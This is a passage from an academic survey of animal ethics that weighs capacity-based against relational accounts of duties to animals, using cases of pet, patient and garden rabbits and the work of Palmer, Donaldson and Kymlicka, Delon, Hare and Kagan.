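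The daughter's rabbit is therefore a citizen. The garden rabbit is probably a denizen, so the veterinarian may fence off her lettuces but may not kill the rabbit to save them.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's case for citizenship overlaps with Palmer's argument. They write in *Political Animals* that people brought domesticated animals into society and closed off the animals' other options, and so must accept them as members. The main difference is who has the duty. Palmer assigns it to those who breed, keep or benefit from the animals. Citizenship makes it a duty of society as a whole, so if an owner abandons her dog, the state has to step in as it would for a child. This also explains why the lifelong vegan should help the abandoned dog.

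Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, objects that membership should not determine what people owe an animal. He thinks the rights Donaldson and Kymlicka reserve for citizens protect interests that all sentient animals have. A dog has a right to live among people because it needs a safe place, but a deer also needs a safe place, which may be a forest. All animals have an interest in health, and saving wild ones from a slow and painful death may only require adding a chemical to their waterhole. He argues that wild animals sometimes have a stronger claim than pets to public money for health care, because pets have owners who can pay.

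Cochrane can still allow people to treat some animals differently from others. In his theory, every sentient animal has the same abstract rights, such as a right to life, but other considerations can outweigh them. What such a right requires in a particular case depends on weighing all the interests and burdens involved. Gazelles usually have no concrete right to protection from lions, because protecting them would be very difficult and would harm lions and scavengers. But it is fairly easy to protect whales from human hunters, or garden birds from a pet cat that could wear a collar.

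Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that children also have parents who can pay, and nobody proposes spending the money for children's health care on wild animals instead. They add that public health care depends on members accepting check-ups, vaccinations and rules that reduce risk, so including wild animals would require trapping them and controlling how they live. They still think people should run refuges for wild animals injured by human activity, and help after natural disasters if they can do so without undermining the animals' independence.

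The point about trapping is sound, but Cochrane can accept it, because it concerns what would be bad for the animals. If the medicine could be put in a waterhole, nobody would have to trap them, and only membership could justify refusing. The comparison with children is better evidence that membership matters. But people may think a state should put its own children first partly because other states are supposed to look after theirs, and that reason doesn't apply to wild animals, which no state looks after.

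Donaldson and Kymlicka would say that wild animals have communities of their own. Cochrane doubts this, because the cheetahs, gazelles and locusts on a savannah have no common project, and a starving gazelle might be much better off if people interfered. In *Scale Political*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026) partly answer him by distinguishing communities based on a shared society from those based on a shared place. A herd of gazelles can be a society with its own norms and share a place with cheetahs without forming one society with them.

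Donaldson and Kymlicka also have evidence that some animals shape the societies they live in. In *Political Animals*, they describe a group of baboons that lost its dominant males to tuberculosis. The survivors became more tolerant and cooperative, and young males who joined from other groups learned to behave the same way. The change lasted after all the original survivors had died. This is a good reason not to break up such a group, but it has little bearing on solitary animals. It also doesn't show that a starving gazelle gains anything from its herd's independence.

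### Giving animals a place in democracy

If animals have political rights, people have to decide which animals to represent and how much influence to give them. Paaske and Martin (2026), in *When Animals Enter the Demos*, describe two difficulties. One, which they call the Conflict Problem, is that animals' interests clash with those of people and of other animals. Wind turbines, for example, kill some animals and destroy habitat, but may benefit many more animals by limiting climate change. Democracies usually settle conflicts by compromise or by adding up harms and benefits, but these methods are awkward when an animal's life is at stake.

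The Numbers Problem is that there are trillions of wild animals. If everyone affected by a decision had an equal say in it, animals' interests could routinely block houses, roads and even public health measures.

These difficulties make the combined view harder to defend, because an electorate based on capacities would differ from one based on relations. If everyone with the relevant capacities gets equal representation, animals vastly outnumber people. Limiting representation to members of mixed societies reduces the problem, but Paaske and Martin object that it excludes many animals whose lives depend on political decisions. Donaldson and Kymlicka do give wild animals a voice, since they think people owe them justice across borders and need institutions to represent their claims. But citizenship makes less difference as wild animals get more representation. Nussbaum, in her *Response to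 Alasdair Cochrane*, rejects excluding wild animals from citizenship. She argues that all sentient animals have rights that the law must enforce, and that if this is enough for citizenship, they are all citizens of the world.

In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, Bauböck accepts that animals may be people's moral equals but doubts that they can be political equals. Donaldson and Kymlicka point to sanctuaries where formerly farmed cows, pigs and turkeys work out how to live together, and where people respond to what the animals do, for instance by building a larger pond. Bauböck agrees that this can be a form of shared citizenship on a small scale. But national laws determine the animals' rights there, and the animals cannot take part as equals in making those laws.

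If he is right, a cow's citizenship consists largely of what people owe it, such as care, a share of resources and someone to represent it. People could owe the cow all this because they made it dependent, so Palmer's theory might support much of it without calling the cow a citizen.

In his latest response, *Interspecies Political Scales and the Question of Legitimacy*, Cochrane (2026) agrees with Donaldson and Kymlicka that political communities should overlap and include animals. He remains sceptical that animal groups have established peace and order, given how much violence they contain. He mainly asks why people would accept the burdens of the new communities, which might fall hardest on rural, coastal and Indigenous people who live by hunting and fishing. He thinks people will need to feel solidarity with animals before they will make such sacrifices. A defender of capacity-based accounts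 can agree, since feeling that animals belong to their community may motivate people to fulfil their duties to them, even if membership is not the basis of those duties.

### Two kinds of moral reason

Todd May defends a more general version of the combined view. In *Moral Individualism, Moral Relationalism, and Obligations to Non‐human Animals*, he argues that some moral reasons come from capacities and others from relationships. Neither type reduces to the other, and there is no third type to which both reduce.

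Palmer's hungry cat makes it hard to reduce relational reasons to capacities. The reverse reduction has difficulty with the tortured wild rabbit that was a problem for Delon's theory. May argues that any reduction would conflict with deep intuitions about people and animals. Those intuitions are some evidence for his view, though utilitarians distrust them.

May concludes that the argument from species overlap seems incomplete because it leaves out relational reasons. The argument still has some use, because a relationship with one's own child is a reason to give her extra care but doesn't cancel the reasons against hurting a pig. May's view therefore weakens arguments against factory farming less than it weakens arguments that people must give animals the same help as humans.

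Simon Coghlan, who finds May's account too reductive, tests it on people who love dogs and eat pigs. On May's view, they seem inconsistent unless they can point to a relevant difference in the animals' capacities or in their own relationships with them. Coghlan draws on what the philosopher Roger Scruton called narrative philosophy, which pays attention to the meaning that stories, images and practices give to things. People see a dog as a possible member of the family. This might give them a reason to treat even dogs they have never met differently from pigs, and that reason rests neither simply on capacities nor simply on relationships.

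Coghlan's approach could be accused of conservatism, because racists also have stories and images. He answers that people can reject those as shallow, self-indulgent and full of contempt, as they do with Nazi propaganda. He then uses the approach to criticise how people treat pigs, which could also be members of a family. Pigs are rather large for most homes, but many households don't have room for a Great Dane either. Coghlan suggests that people who can't imagine a pig as part of a family may lack attention and imagination, so they may be inconsistent after all.

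This is a more promising way to criticise a practice than reporting what people think about pigs. Still, pigs fit the idea of a family member largely because they are intelligent and affectionate, and a capacity theorist would mention the same facts. Coghlan can reply that people see why those facts matter through the idea of a family member. Fish are a harder case for him, since few people could imagine a trout as part of the family. If hurting a trout is wrong, the reason is more likely that it can feel pain.

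### When the reasons conflict

Suppose the veterinarian is driving a pet rabbit to her clinic to trim its claws when she sees a wild rabbit trapped under a fallen branch. It will die slowly unless she stops for half an hour to free it. Singer would say she should stop. On Palmer's view, she may stop but has no duty to. On Hedberg's view, which seems the best here, she probably does have a duty, because the rabbit's need is great and she would give up little by stopping. But if the pet were bleeding to death, nearly everyone would expect her to drive on.

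Relations therefore matter but can be outweighed, and none of these authors gives a rule for how much they count. Hedberg holds that duties become stronger as relationships do, but does not say by how much. Cochrane asks people to weigh everything relevant. Warren's principles limit one another but do not settle every case. If May is right that no third type of reason underlies the other two, there may be no common unit for measuring them.

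People can often compare reasons without a common unit. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch knows she should break the promise if she needs to take an injured stranger to hospital. But a veterinarian who must choose between treating a moderately ill pet and a dying wild rabbit has to use her judgement.

Most combined views agree that people may put their own animals first when giving help but may not harm other animals for trivial benefits to their own. They disagree about more serious benefits, such as a cat's food. Palmer (2013) notes in *Companion Cats as Co-Citizens?* that diet is among the responsibilities that come with co-citizenship, and cats naturally eat meat. On Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory, other animals have an inviolable right not to be killed for human benefit. If this right also rules out killing them for a fellow citizen, the owner has to find her cat another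 diet. Warren's anti-cruelty principle might let her buy the meat if no other food would do. Stronger reasons can override Palmer's duty not to harm animals, so the owner would have to decide whether her cat's dependence on her is strong enough. Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory gives the clearest answer, but if no meatless diet kept the cat healthy, its owner could not both feed it properly and respect the rights of the animals it eats.

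## Relations as part of moral status itself

An owner who has made her cat dependent on her must feed it. On Palmer's view, this dependence gives the owner an extra duty, but the cat has the same moral status as any stray. Warren's interspecific principle gives the household cat a stronger moral status that everyone should respect. Delon tries to reach a similar conclusion from assumptions that capacity theorists already share.

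### No moral difference without some other difference

If one cat has a higher moral status than another, so that people owe it more, the two cats must also differ in some other way. Philosophers express this by saying that moral properties *supervene* on other properties. One class of properties supervenes on another if any two things alike in the second must also be alike in the first. Health, for example, supervenes on the state of the body, so if two rabbits' bodies are exactly alike, one rabbit can't be healthy while the other is ill.

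Rachels's demand for consistency relies on the same idea. Delon accepts the demand but points out that the definition leaves open which properties belong in the second class, which philosophers call the base, and that these could include relations. Suppose that two cats are alike in all their own features, and that living with a person is the only relation that matters morally. The cats can then differ in moral status only if one lives with a person and the other does not. Someone who gives the cat that lives with a person a higher status is consistent, provided she would do the same for any other cat that lives with a person.

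This shows that relations could matter, but a rule that favoured cats born on a Tuesday would be consistent too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts species membership as a relational feature and gives a case where it seems just as irrelevant. In this case, McMahan's Superchimps have become a separate species, and one of them has a disability that leaves it with the mind of an ordinary chimpanzee. If status came from belonging to a species with sophisticated minds, this animal would have a far higher status than an ordinary chimpanzee, although the two differ only in their classification. Delon therefore has to show that some relations matter in a way that classification does not.

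### From value to moral status

Something has final value if it is worth valuing for its own sake and not just, like a banknote, as a means to something else. In *Moral Status, Final Value, and Extrinsic Properties*, Delon (2014) complains that philosophers often confuse final value with intrinsic value, which depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties. He borrows Kagan's example of the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. A perfect copy would write just as well, but people value the original for its own sake because of its history, which the copy lacks.

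The argument then runs as follows:

1. Whatever has moral status also has final value.
2. A thing's moral status depends on the same properties that give it final value.
3. Some things have final value partly because of their extrinsic properties.
4. Some of those things have moral status.
5. So the moral status of some things depends partly on their extrinsic properties.

The first premise is fairly safe, because someone who owes a pig decent treatment owes it for the pig's own sake. The fourth premise excludes Lincoln's pen, since nothing can go well or badly for a pen, but it includes Delon's cat. Delon values her for her own sake partly because he rescued and adopted her and she depends on him. A cat in another city that is otherwise exactly like her has none of these properties.

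The second premise is more doubtful. Suppose a cat had been asleep on Lincoln's desk while he signed. The cat would have had the same kind of historical value as the pen, but nobody would have owed it better food than they owed other cats. An animal can therefore have final value because of its history or its ability to enjoy life, but of these two, only the ability to enjoy life affects its moral status.

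Delon can repair the premise. He says that moral status protects a being's interests, and in his later work on personhood he lets only properties and relations that bear on a being's flourishing affect its status. Sleeping on a famous desk did nothing for the cat's flourishing, so it no longer affects the cat's status. But final value then plays little part in the argument, which now depends on whether relations affect how well an animal's life goes and whether they thereby give everyone reasons.

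Relations affect how well an animal's life goes. Delon uses the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's definition, on which a being has moral status if there is a reason not to harm it simply because the harm is bad for it. How bad something is for an animal often depends on the animal's surroundings. If an owner goes away for a week without leaving food, a cat that lives in a flat may starve, while one that hunts in a barn will hardly suffer.

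### Vulnerability

Delon distinguishes vulnerability from fragility. A vase is fragile because of what it is made of, so a perfect copy would be fragile too, even in a padded box. Vulnerability is more like weight, which depends on where a thing is. A rabbit, for example, would weigh less on the Moon.

The perfect copy of the pet rabbit, out in a field with foxes, is vulnerable in this sense, and anyone who finds it has a reason to protect it for its own sake. Delon concludes that part of an animal's moral status can be extrinsic.

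One of Delon's examples, the Harvard Oncomouse, doesn't fit this argument. He mentions the mouse, which scientists engineered to develop cancer, as an animal that people have made vulnerable. But its tendency to develop cancer is in its genes, and a perfect copy would share it, so the mouse is fragile in Delon's own terms.

McMahan could also answer that the two rabbits have the same claim to protection, and that the foxes only determine what the claim requires at the moment. If someone left the hutch open, the original would have just as strong a claim as the copy. On Delon's account, a swimmer's moral status would apparently rise when she gets cramp and fall again when a lifeguard brings her ashore, which is odd. Delon can accept this because he thinks moral status consists in certain obligations and so can vary as they do, whereas Warren treated it as one basis of obligations among several.

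Delon's view sounds more natural when the vulnerability lasts. Children have rights to education and parental care that most adults lack, and they have no right to vote. These differences last for years and everyone has to respect them, so they resemble a status much more than the swimmer's cramp does. Delon grants that a child's undeveloped abilities explain much of this, but how much protection she needs also depends on her society. He thinks the same is true of domesticated animals.

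### How one person's cat can give everyone a reason

Delon's other argument starts from the bond between a person and their cat. He agrees with McMahan that his special duty to look after his cat is agent-relative, so a stranger does not have to buy her food. But people can rarely look after anyone without others' cooperation. Delon points out that parents depend on schools, health care, and other people accepting that they put their own children first. Similarly, a cat's owner needs a veterinarian, a landlord who allows animals, and neighbours who won't take the cat for themselves.

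A relation between two individuals can give people outside it what Delon calls second-order reasons, which are reasons to enable someone to act on his own reasons. A cat's owner has a reason to feed her, and everyone else has a reason to let him and sometimes to help. Delon thinks they owe this to the cat as well as to the owner. If the owner neglects the cat, he wrongs her, and other people have a reason to prevent it or at least to blame him.

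Delon thinks a bond has this effect only if it is reasonable. He thinks keeping a cat usually is, because cats and people can both live better together. A utilitarian could defend pet-keeping in a similar way, since complete impartiality would force people to give up attachments that make them and their animals happy. Delon accepts that argument, but he also wants to explain why neglecting a cat wrongs the cat herself.

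Strangers do seem to have second-order reasons, but these may show nothing about moral status. If Anna promises to meet Ben for lunch, everyone has a reason not to lock her in her office, partly for Ben's sake, but arranging lunch has not raised Ben's moral status. Warren lists promises and personal relationships together as sources of obligation other than status. Delon treats relationships as part of status because they create obligations for people outside them, but promises do that too. He could reply that the cat's whole life depends on her bond with her owner, while Ben can eat alone. That is true, but capacity theorists can also take into account how much each has at stake.

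Ordinary opinion may support Delon's view. *A Plea for Descriptive Zooethics* describes a survey of people's intuitions about particular cases, and proposes that people attribute moral status based on both intrinsic and extrinsic properties. Delon argues that such intuitions need not be unreliable, since people may still endorse them on reflection. However, people also attribute less moral status to cows after eating beef, so their taking an extrinsic property into account is only weak evidence that they should.

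### The drowning puppy and the wood mouse

Huth also bases obligations on vulnerability, but he uses the term more broadly than Delon. Delon judges an animal's vulnerability by comparing it with a duplicate in a safer place, so a well-kept rabbit may not be especially vulnerable. For Huth, every living body is vulnerable because it needs food, water and somewhere to live, and others can always hurt it. Like Gunkel and Coeckelbergh, he draws on Levinas's idea that another being can call for a response before anyone has examined its capacities. On this view, even walking past a hedgehog trapped in a fence is a response to it.

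Huth draws on the philosopher Judith Butler to explain why people notice some animals' vulnerability more readily than others'. In *Frames of War* (2009), Butler argues that socially learned "frames" affect whose lives people can recognise as lives that could be lost. Butler calls a life "grievable" if its loss would count as a loss. Huth applies this to rats. People take sick pet rats to the veterinarian, and laboratories must provide some veterinary care for theirs, but hardly anyone would grieve for a rat in a sewer. Both the frames and the animals' place in human society can change. Blackbirds, for instance, only began living alongside people in the nineteenth century.

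Huth's example of the drowning puppy and wood mouse builds on a case from the philosopher Angela Martin, who thinks that people have the same duty to rescue a wild animal as a puppy. Huth agrees, as long as the case concerns one person at the water's edge. The person enters a brief relationship with the mouse by coming across it, and can respond to its need even after learning to think of mice as vermin.

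He doubts that a whole society could treat mice and dogs equally, so he separates *relationships*, which hold between particular individuals, from *relations*, the social structures that exist before any two individuals meet. He accepts Delon's idea of reasonable partiality, but thinks these wider relations are what make it reasonable.

Huth argues against Palmer with his other drowning case, in which someone should save an unknown child before her own puppy. The rescuer has made the puppy dependent on her, but not the child. Palmer could answer that the child has more to lose by dying, but Huth thinks the rescuer should also save a child with a severe cognitive disability first, so the example shows that dependency cannot explain everything. Huth's own explanation is that society frames children and dogs differently. That explains why people would be appalled at a rescuer who chose the puppy,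 but it doesn't show that they would be right.

The difficulty is that Huth gives frames two different roles. He says that moral behaviour responds to an individual's vulnerability and not to frames, which suggests that frames only help or hinder people in seeing what they already owe. In that case the sewer rat has as strong a claim as the pet rat, and people are failing to notice it. But he also says that frames determine in advance how far responsibility extends. If that means the sewer rat really has a weaker claim, then the strength of its claim depends on how many people would grieve for it.

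Huth wants frames to have the stronger role because he thinks people cannot recognise everything equally, just as they cannot pay attention to everything at once. Without some structure, he thinks, they could not tell a baby's vulnerability from that of smallpox. But the obvious difference is that babies, unlike viruses, can feel. Huth is reluctant to rely on this because he wants bodily vulnerability to replace the capacity for conscious suffering as the basis of ethics. He therefore needs frames to exclude the virus, and frames that can exclude a virus can also exclude a rat. His theory would be more convincing if frames had only the first role and sentience were what separated the baby and the rat from the virus.

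### Whether relations are just more characteristics

On the broad reading of Rachels that Monsó and Grimm defend, an individual's relations are among its characteristics, so the contrast between the two disappears. Being Delon's companion is a fact about his cat, just as having whiskers is. Palmer is also a moral individualist on this reading, because she asks how a particular animal became vulnerable. Monsó and Grimm suggest calling the position Delon attacks "moral intrinsicalism". Delon himself uses a similar term, "intrinsicalism", for that position's central assumption.

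Rachels excluded group memberships, but Monsó and Grimm argue that belonging to a group can sometimes "turn equals into unequals". Their example is a football coach who admits only his own players to training. If it is wrong to favour humans over other animals, it must be because species is irrelevant, not because a species is a group. Moral individualism itself doesn't settle which characteristics are relevant, so someone who believes that God created humans in his own image could count being human as one of them.

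This is right about the word "characteristic", so quoting Rachels isn't enough to dismiss relations. But it mostly changes how the dispute is worded. Delon and McMahan could agree to call a cat's relation to her owner one of her characteristics and still disagree about whether it is part of her moral status.

The football example also supports Delon less than it seems to. Suppose a passer-by whom the coach has kept out of training collapses from the heat beside the pitch. The coach may not refuse her water just because she isn't on the team. Membership affects who gets to train but not who should get help in an emergency, so the passer-by appears to have the same moral status as the players. McMahan could describe the coach's duty to train his own team as an ordinary agent-relative reason. Delon could reply that other people also have a reason to keep off the pitch and let the team train,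 but few would count this reason as part of the players' moral status.

Rachels eventually suggested that philosophers might do without the notion of moral status. According to Delon, he thought it more accurate to ask which of an individual's characteristics justify each kind of treatment, though he allowed that talk of status is convenient for public policy. On this approach, much of the disagreement between Delon and McMahan disappears, since both can say that a stranger should protect a rabbit from foxes and should not stop an owner from feeding her cat. But a change of vocabulary cannot settle whether a relation ever gives a stranger a reason that does not come from anyone's needs or interests.

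### Two identical rabbits

We can test this with the perfect copy of the pet rabbit. Suppose both rabbits have fallen into a river and a stranger can save only one. The copy has the same memories as the original. Whichever rabbit survives will go home to the veterinarian's daughter, who will never know there were two. Each rabbit would enjoy living with her as much as the other would, and she would be equally fond of either.

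If the daughter were on the bank and could tell the original from the copy, she would surely have a reason to save the original, which she had brought up. It is much harder to believe that the stranger has one. If the original's bond with the daughter were part of its moral status, in a sense that binds everyone, the stranger should have at least a slight reason to prefer it. Delon could reply that the daughter owes the original her care and that the stranger, by saving the copy, would prevent her from giving it. But the copy would lose its whole life by drowning, just as the original would, and it seems perfectly fair for the stranger to toss a coin. This supports McMahan's view that such bonds give reasons only to those who share them, although intuitions about perfect copies are not very reliable.

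The example also complicates Delon's claim that capacities and relations interact. He says, for instance, that domestication can strengthen an animal's needs and expectations, so that similar animals in different settings develop different interests. This is true, but once a rabbit has learned to expect food at six, the expectation is in its mind. The copy has the same expectation, even though nobody has ever fed it. A life with people can therefore create new claims partly by changing what the animal is like, and a capacity theorist can easily count those claims.

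If frames only affect recognition, Huth's theory supports choosing by coin toss. The two rabbits are equally vulnerable in the water, so the stranger would owe both the same, even if he were more likely to notice one he thought of as a pet than one he thought of as a wild animal. If frames also affect what people owe, the stranger should save whichever rabbit he takes for a pet, which might be the copy. Monsó and Grimm can say that the rabbits have different characteristics, because only one of them grew up with the girl. Their principle then requires the stranger to ask whether this difference is relevant, but it doesn't answer that question.

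### When the relation is being a pest

If living with people can raise an animal's status, being a pest might lower it, because "pest" also describes an animal's relation to people. Delon recognizes this danger and replies that the animal's capacities matter too, and that people must settle conflicts with pests by considering everything relevant, not just their own dislike.

Delon also sets two limits on partiality. The relationship must not be discriminatory, and people cannot give something a moral status merely by attributing one to it. A mountain does not acquire interests because people worship it, and a rat presumably does not lose any because people call it vermin. Delon summarises these limits as a requirement that partiality be "impartially endorsable". Someone who considers everyone's interests could endorse the practice of keeping cats, which is good for many cats and their owners,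 but would have no reason to endorse contempt for rats. This requirement is sensible, but it means that the moral significance of a relation depends partly on a standard that is not itself relational.

More surprisingly, Delon's theory implies that being regarded as a pest strengthens an animal's claim to protection. The theory holds that vulnerability strengthens this claim, and because people trap and poison pests, a rabbit with that reputation is more vulnerable than an identical rabbit that nobody minds. Martin's theory supports a similar conclusion. As Huth reports, she thinks individuals are particularly vulnerable when prejudice makes others more likely to treat their interests unjustly. The gardener may still have good reason to keep the rabbit out, but that reason is the damage to her lettuces rather than the rabbit's reputation.

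Huth has more difficulty with pests. He admits that people may hardly be able to see a sewer rat as a vulnerable being, and he relies on chance encounters and criticism from within a practice to change this. If frames help determine what people owe a rat, its poor reputation counts against it in the meantime.

Monsó and Grimm treat being a pest as one more characteristic. They would have to explain why being a pest does not justify killing a rabbit, when not being on a football team justifies keeping a passer-by off the pitch during training. They could reply that the passer-by misses only an afternoon's training, whereas the rabbit loses its life.

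## Capacities as the explanation, practices as the source of specific norms

Whether being a pet is part of a rabbit's moral status matters less if relations can make a difference in some other way. Suppose the veterinarian's three rabbits all matter because they can suffer, and being a pet, a patient or a pest only helps to settle who should do what for them. Capacities would then answer one question and practices another, so a philosopher could accept both. This two-stage view runs as follows:

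1. People can wrong an animal because of its own capacities. If it can suffer, for example, its suffering is bad for it, which gives everyone a reason not to cause that suffering and to relieve it.
2. Those capacities leave a great deal open, such as who has to help the animal, how soon, and at whose expense.
3. Shared practices fill much of this gap, because they give people roles such as owner and veterinarian and rules that go with them.
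4. A practice can do this only if it is a faithful way of responding to the reasons that the animal's capacities provide.
5. So an animal's capacities explain why people owe it anything, and practices turn this into specific duties for particular people.

The argument combines claims that different philosophers hold. Singer, McMahan and Korsgaard all accept something like the first premise. Palmer accepts a version of the second, since she thinks an animal's sentience doesn't settle who has to help it, though she would settle that by asking how the animal came to need help. Diamond gives practices a larger role than the third premise does, but she rejects the first. Linder comes closest to the fourth by testing ordinary conceptions against animals' capacities.

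Thomas Aquinas described human law in a similar way in the thirteenth century. He thought that some laws follow from natural law as conclusions, as a ban on murder follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Other laws settle details that natural law leaves open. Natural law requires people to punish wrongdoers, but they have to choose the punishment, much as a builder who must build a house still has to choose its shape. A ban on kicking rabbits for fun would be a conclusion in this sense, while a clinic's rules about who checks on the rabbits overnight would settle a detail.

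### Everyday rules within a single theory

Some philosophers reach a similar structure by asking which rules people should follow from day to day if a more abstract theory is true. The utilitarian R. M. Hare did so in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel who knows the consequences of every action, has no favourites and thinks instantly, so it can work out the best action each time. People can't do this, because they lack the time and the facts and tend to deceive themselves in their own favour. Hare concluded that in everyday life they should follow fairly simple rules, and follow them so firmly that they feel bad about breaking them. He called this the intuitive level of moral thinking. At the critical level, people reason more like the archangel to choose the rules and to resolve conflicts between them.

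Hare used the two levels to explain special duties. A mother who tried to care equally for every child in the world would probably look after none of them well, so children do better if parents put their own first. The same reasoning applies to pets. If everyone in a town were equally responsible for every pet rabbit, many would go hungry because each person would assume somebody else had fed them.

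Gary Varner applied Hare's theory to animals in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012). He counted professional codes and laws among the rules of the intuitive level, along with common morality and each person's own principles. A professional code can be more detailed than a rule for everyone, because veterinarians keep meeting the same kinds of cases. A utilitarian veterinarian can put her patients first without calculating, and the critical level explains why this is usually for the best.

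But she probably thinks she owes the rabbit care because it is her patient, and would be surprised to hear that she is carrying out a useful policy. Hare could reply that she *should* think this, since people who regard a rule as a mere policy soon make exceptions for themselves. That explains why her belief is useful without showing that it is true, and a defender of practices wants to say that it is true.

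Jeff Sebo thinks that rights theorists need two levels as much as utilitarians do. On his view, both can accept a single theory for all animals and still use practical rules that emphasize individual rights more for some animals and total welfare more for others. The rules depend on how strong the animals' interests are, how many animals there are, how often their needs conflict, how far people are to blame for their troubles, and whether people can deal with each animal individually. They don't differ because some animals matter more. Someone who lives with a mouse can attend to what that mouse wants, while a council making policy for all the mice in a city has to consider how many there are.

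Sebo's *Are individuals or ecological wholes what matter?* distinguishes the most basic unit of moral analysis from the most helpful one. Dogs and cars consist of particles, but when Sebo walks his dog, he predicts what dogs and cars will do without thinking about particles. Similarly, individual animals may be what matters most basically, while people making decisions about whole regions do better to think about ecosystems. The distinction also applies to patients and pets. "It's my patient" may be the most helpful thought for a veterinarian at work, even if the rabbit matters because it can suffer.

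But whether a category is helpful depends on the purpose it is used for. "Livestock" is a very helpful category for someone who wants to produce cheap meat. The purpose of the second stage therefore has to come from outside that stage, from whatever makes the animals matter.

### How far to simplify

Kagan also lets human limitations shape the rules. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, he recommends "practical realism", which means judging moral rules by realistic assumptions about what people can know and bring themselves to do. Capacities vary almost continuously from one animal to the next, so on his view status might too. But people using a scheme with hundreds of levels would constantly put animals on the wrong one. Kagan therefore expects the best rules to recognise about half a dozen levels at most, and to assign animals to them mainly by species or broader biological group. As an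 illustration, he puts rabbits on a middle level with cows and squirrels, with dogs, pigs and parrots above them and most birds, fish and reptiles below.

Kagan allows exceptions for individuals who are obviously unusual. If a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a person who wrote poetry and discussed plans for next summer, people would almost certainly notice, and they should treat the dog as a person. He applies the same reasoning to humans with very severe cognitive disabilities, whose status he thinks may be lower than other people's. But he adds that people may be unable to bring themselves to treat these humans no better than animals with similar minds. In that case, the best rules would give them a higher status than their capacities would suggest.

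So a fact about the people who follow the rules can raise someone's status. This resembles the two-stage view, but Kagan's second stage consists of human psychology and biological groups. It does not distinguish a pet rabbit from a rabbit treated as a pest, because both belong to the same biological group.

Bob Fischer, Clare Palmer and T. J. Kasperbauer do make room for that distinction. They argue that if it is a merit in a moral theory that ordinary people could come to live by it, then theories with different principles for different groups deserve a hearing. They sketch one with three groups:

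- Pets belong with humans, because many owners treat them as family, and they have protections close to rights.
- People may harm farm and laboratory animals if this has the best results overall, but anyone who keeps such animals must not let their welfare fall below a certain threshold.
- When managing wild animals, people may put ecosystems first as long as they act as humanely as possible. Those responsible for large-scale harm, such as an oil spill, have some duty to make it good.

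Fischer, Palmer and Kasperbauer want a moral theory to be as demanding as people can realistically accept. Their account applies different principles to a pet rabbit and a laboratory rabbit, although the two have the same capacities, because of what people can manage. That is a good reason for reformers to begin with modest demands, but a weaker reason to think that morality requires nothing more. Fischer and colleagues also acknowledge that someone might once have wrongly thought that a workable morality had to accept racism, which shows how easily people can mistake a habit for a fixed limit.

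### Making sense of an action without justifying it

Linder gives practices another role, which is to explain actions. A reason can explain what someone does without justifying it. In an example from the philosopher David Velleman, Parkinson's disease can be the reason why a man trembles without being a reason *for* him to tremble. Linder thinks ordinary conceptions provide explanatory reasons. When a woman is cutting a rabbit open with a scalpel, "It's my patient" makes sense of what she is doing, both to her and to anyone watching. To show that she is right to do it, she needs a moral principle and some facts about the rabbit.

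(Both views speak of explanation, but they explain different things. In the two-stage view, capacities explain why an animal matters. In Linder's thesis, ordinary conceptions explain why a person acts.)

Linder thinks people need such explanations to act autonomously. On the theory of action Linder adopts, a person fully governs her behaviour only if she can understand it as something a person like her would do. Velleman compares agents to actors, who have to know which part they are playing. A veterinarian can't see herself as a veterinarian unless she can see some animals as patients, just as nobody could be a lion tamer in a world without circus animals. Some people therefore need ordinary conceptions of animals to act autonomously towards them.

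This stops short of the third premise, because being a moral patient doesn't settle what anyone owes the rabbit. But Linder describes a movement between everyday and abstract thinking that comes close to that premise. Suppose Regan convinces the veterinarian that rabbits are subjects of a life. She still has a pet rabbit at home, and she asks what respect for such an animal requires. She then goes back to treating it as a pet, but with more attention to what it wants. She may, for example, let it decide whether to play. If she concludes that *owning* a rabbit is incompatible with respecting it, she will have to see it differently, perhaps as a companion.

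The same idea helps explain why moral arguments so often fail to change people. Linder imagines a hunter, Mr. Doom, whose upbringing, community and ideals all revolve around hunting. To accept an argument for animal rights, he would have to become a different person, and he wouldn't learn how from the argument. Linder thinks he would also need new ways of spending time with animals, much as someone who knows only meat dishes needs recipes (Singer's *Animal Liberation Now* includes vegan ones) as well as reasons to stop eating meat.

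Mr. Doom, who can see animals only as quarry, is also a problem for the theory. If people act autonomously only on reasons that fit their idea of themselves, he seems unable to act autonomously on any reason to spare an animal. Linder replies that such a man isn't fully autonomous, because he fails to grasp the basic fact that animals have aims of their own. That reply deals with an extreme case that Linder doubts exists. Most hunters know that deer have aims and hunt them anyway. Linder accepts that these hunters' moral reasons may conflict with the reasons that give their lives meaning, and the theory doesn't settle which should take priority.

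### Pain relief for the three rabbits

Suppose a dog has bitten all three rabbits, leaving each with an equally painful leg wound, and the veterinarian has a drug that would relieve the pain. Each rabbit's pain is bad for it, which gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so and explains why a painkiller is an appropriate response. But the patient's injury doesn't explain why this veterinarian, rather than the one across town, should treat it.

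| Rabbit | What its capacities contribute | What practices contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | A reason for anyone to relieve its pain | The veterinarian has to treat it, because she accepted it at her clinic. Her profession has rules about the owner's consent, records and aftercare. |
| Pet | The same reason | The family has to notice that it is in pain and pay for treatment. The veterinarian may ask a colleague to treat it, as doctors often do with their own relatives. |
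| Garden rabbit | The same reason, and a fear of people that makes long treatment distressing | Nobody has the job of treating it, unless there is a rescue service for wild animals. |

The garden rabbit shows how easily a difference in treatment can be attributed to practices when it comes from the animal's capacities. Being caught and caged for several days may terrify a wild rabbit, so a single injection, or a quick death if the wound is very bad, may be kinder than the treatment that suits the pet. A veterinarian who gives the garden rabbit less treatment for this reason is responding to its capacities. If she gives it less because it is a pest, she is relying on a practice, and on the two-stage view the rabbit still has a claim to relief.

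We can check that capacities and practices play these different roles by changing one at a time. If the patient turned out to have no feeling in its leg, the clinic's rules about pain relief would serve no purpose in this case, regardless of what the owner had signed. If the town set up a rescue service, its staff would have to treat the garden rabbit, and the veterinarian might only have to phone them, even though the rabbit's capacities had not changed.

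The two-stage view therefore describes existing roles and also supports creating new ones. When no one is responsible for animals in pain, their pain gives people some reason to create a role for helping them. For example, the pain of Anderson's starving dolphins might give a government a reason to make its coastguard responsible for them.

### Reasons that begin with a practice

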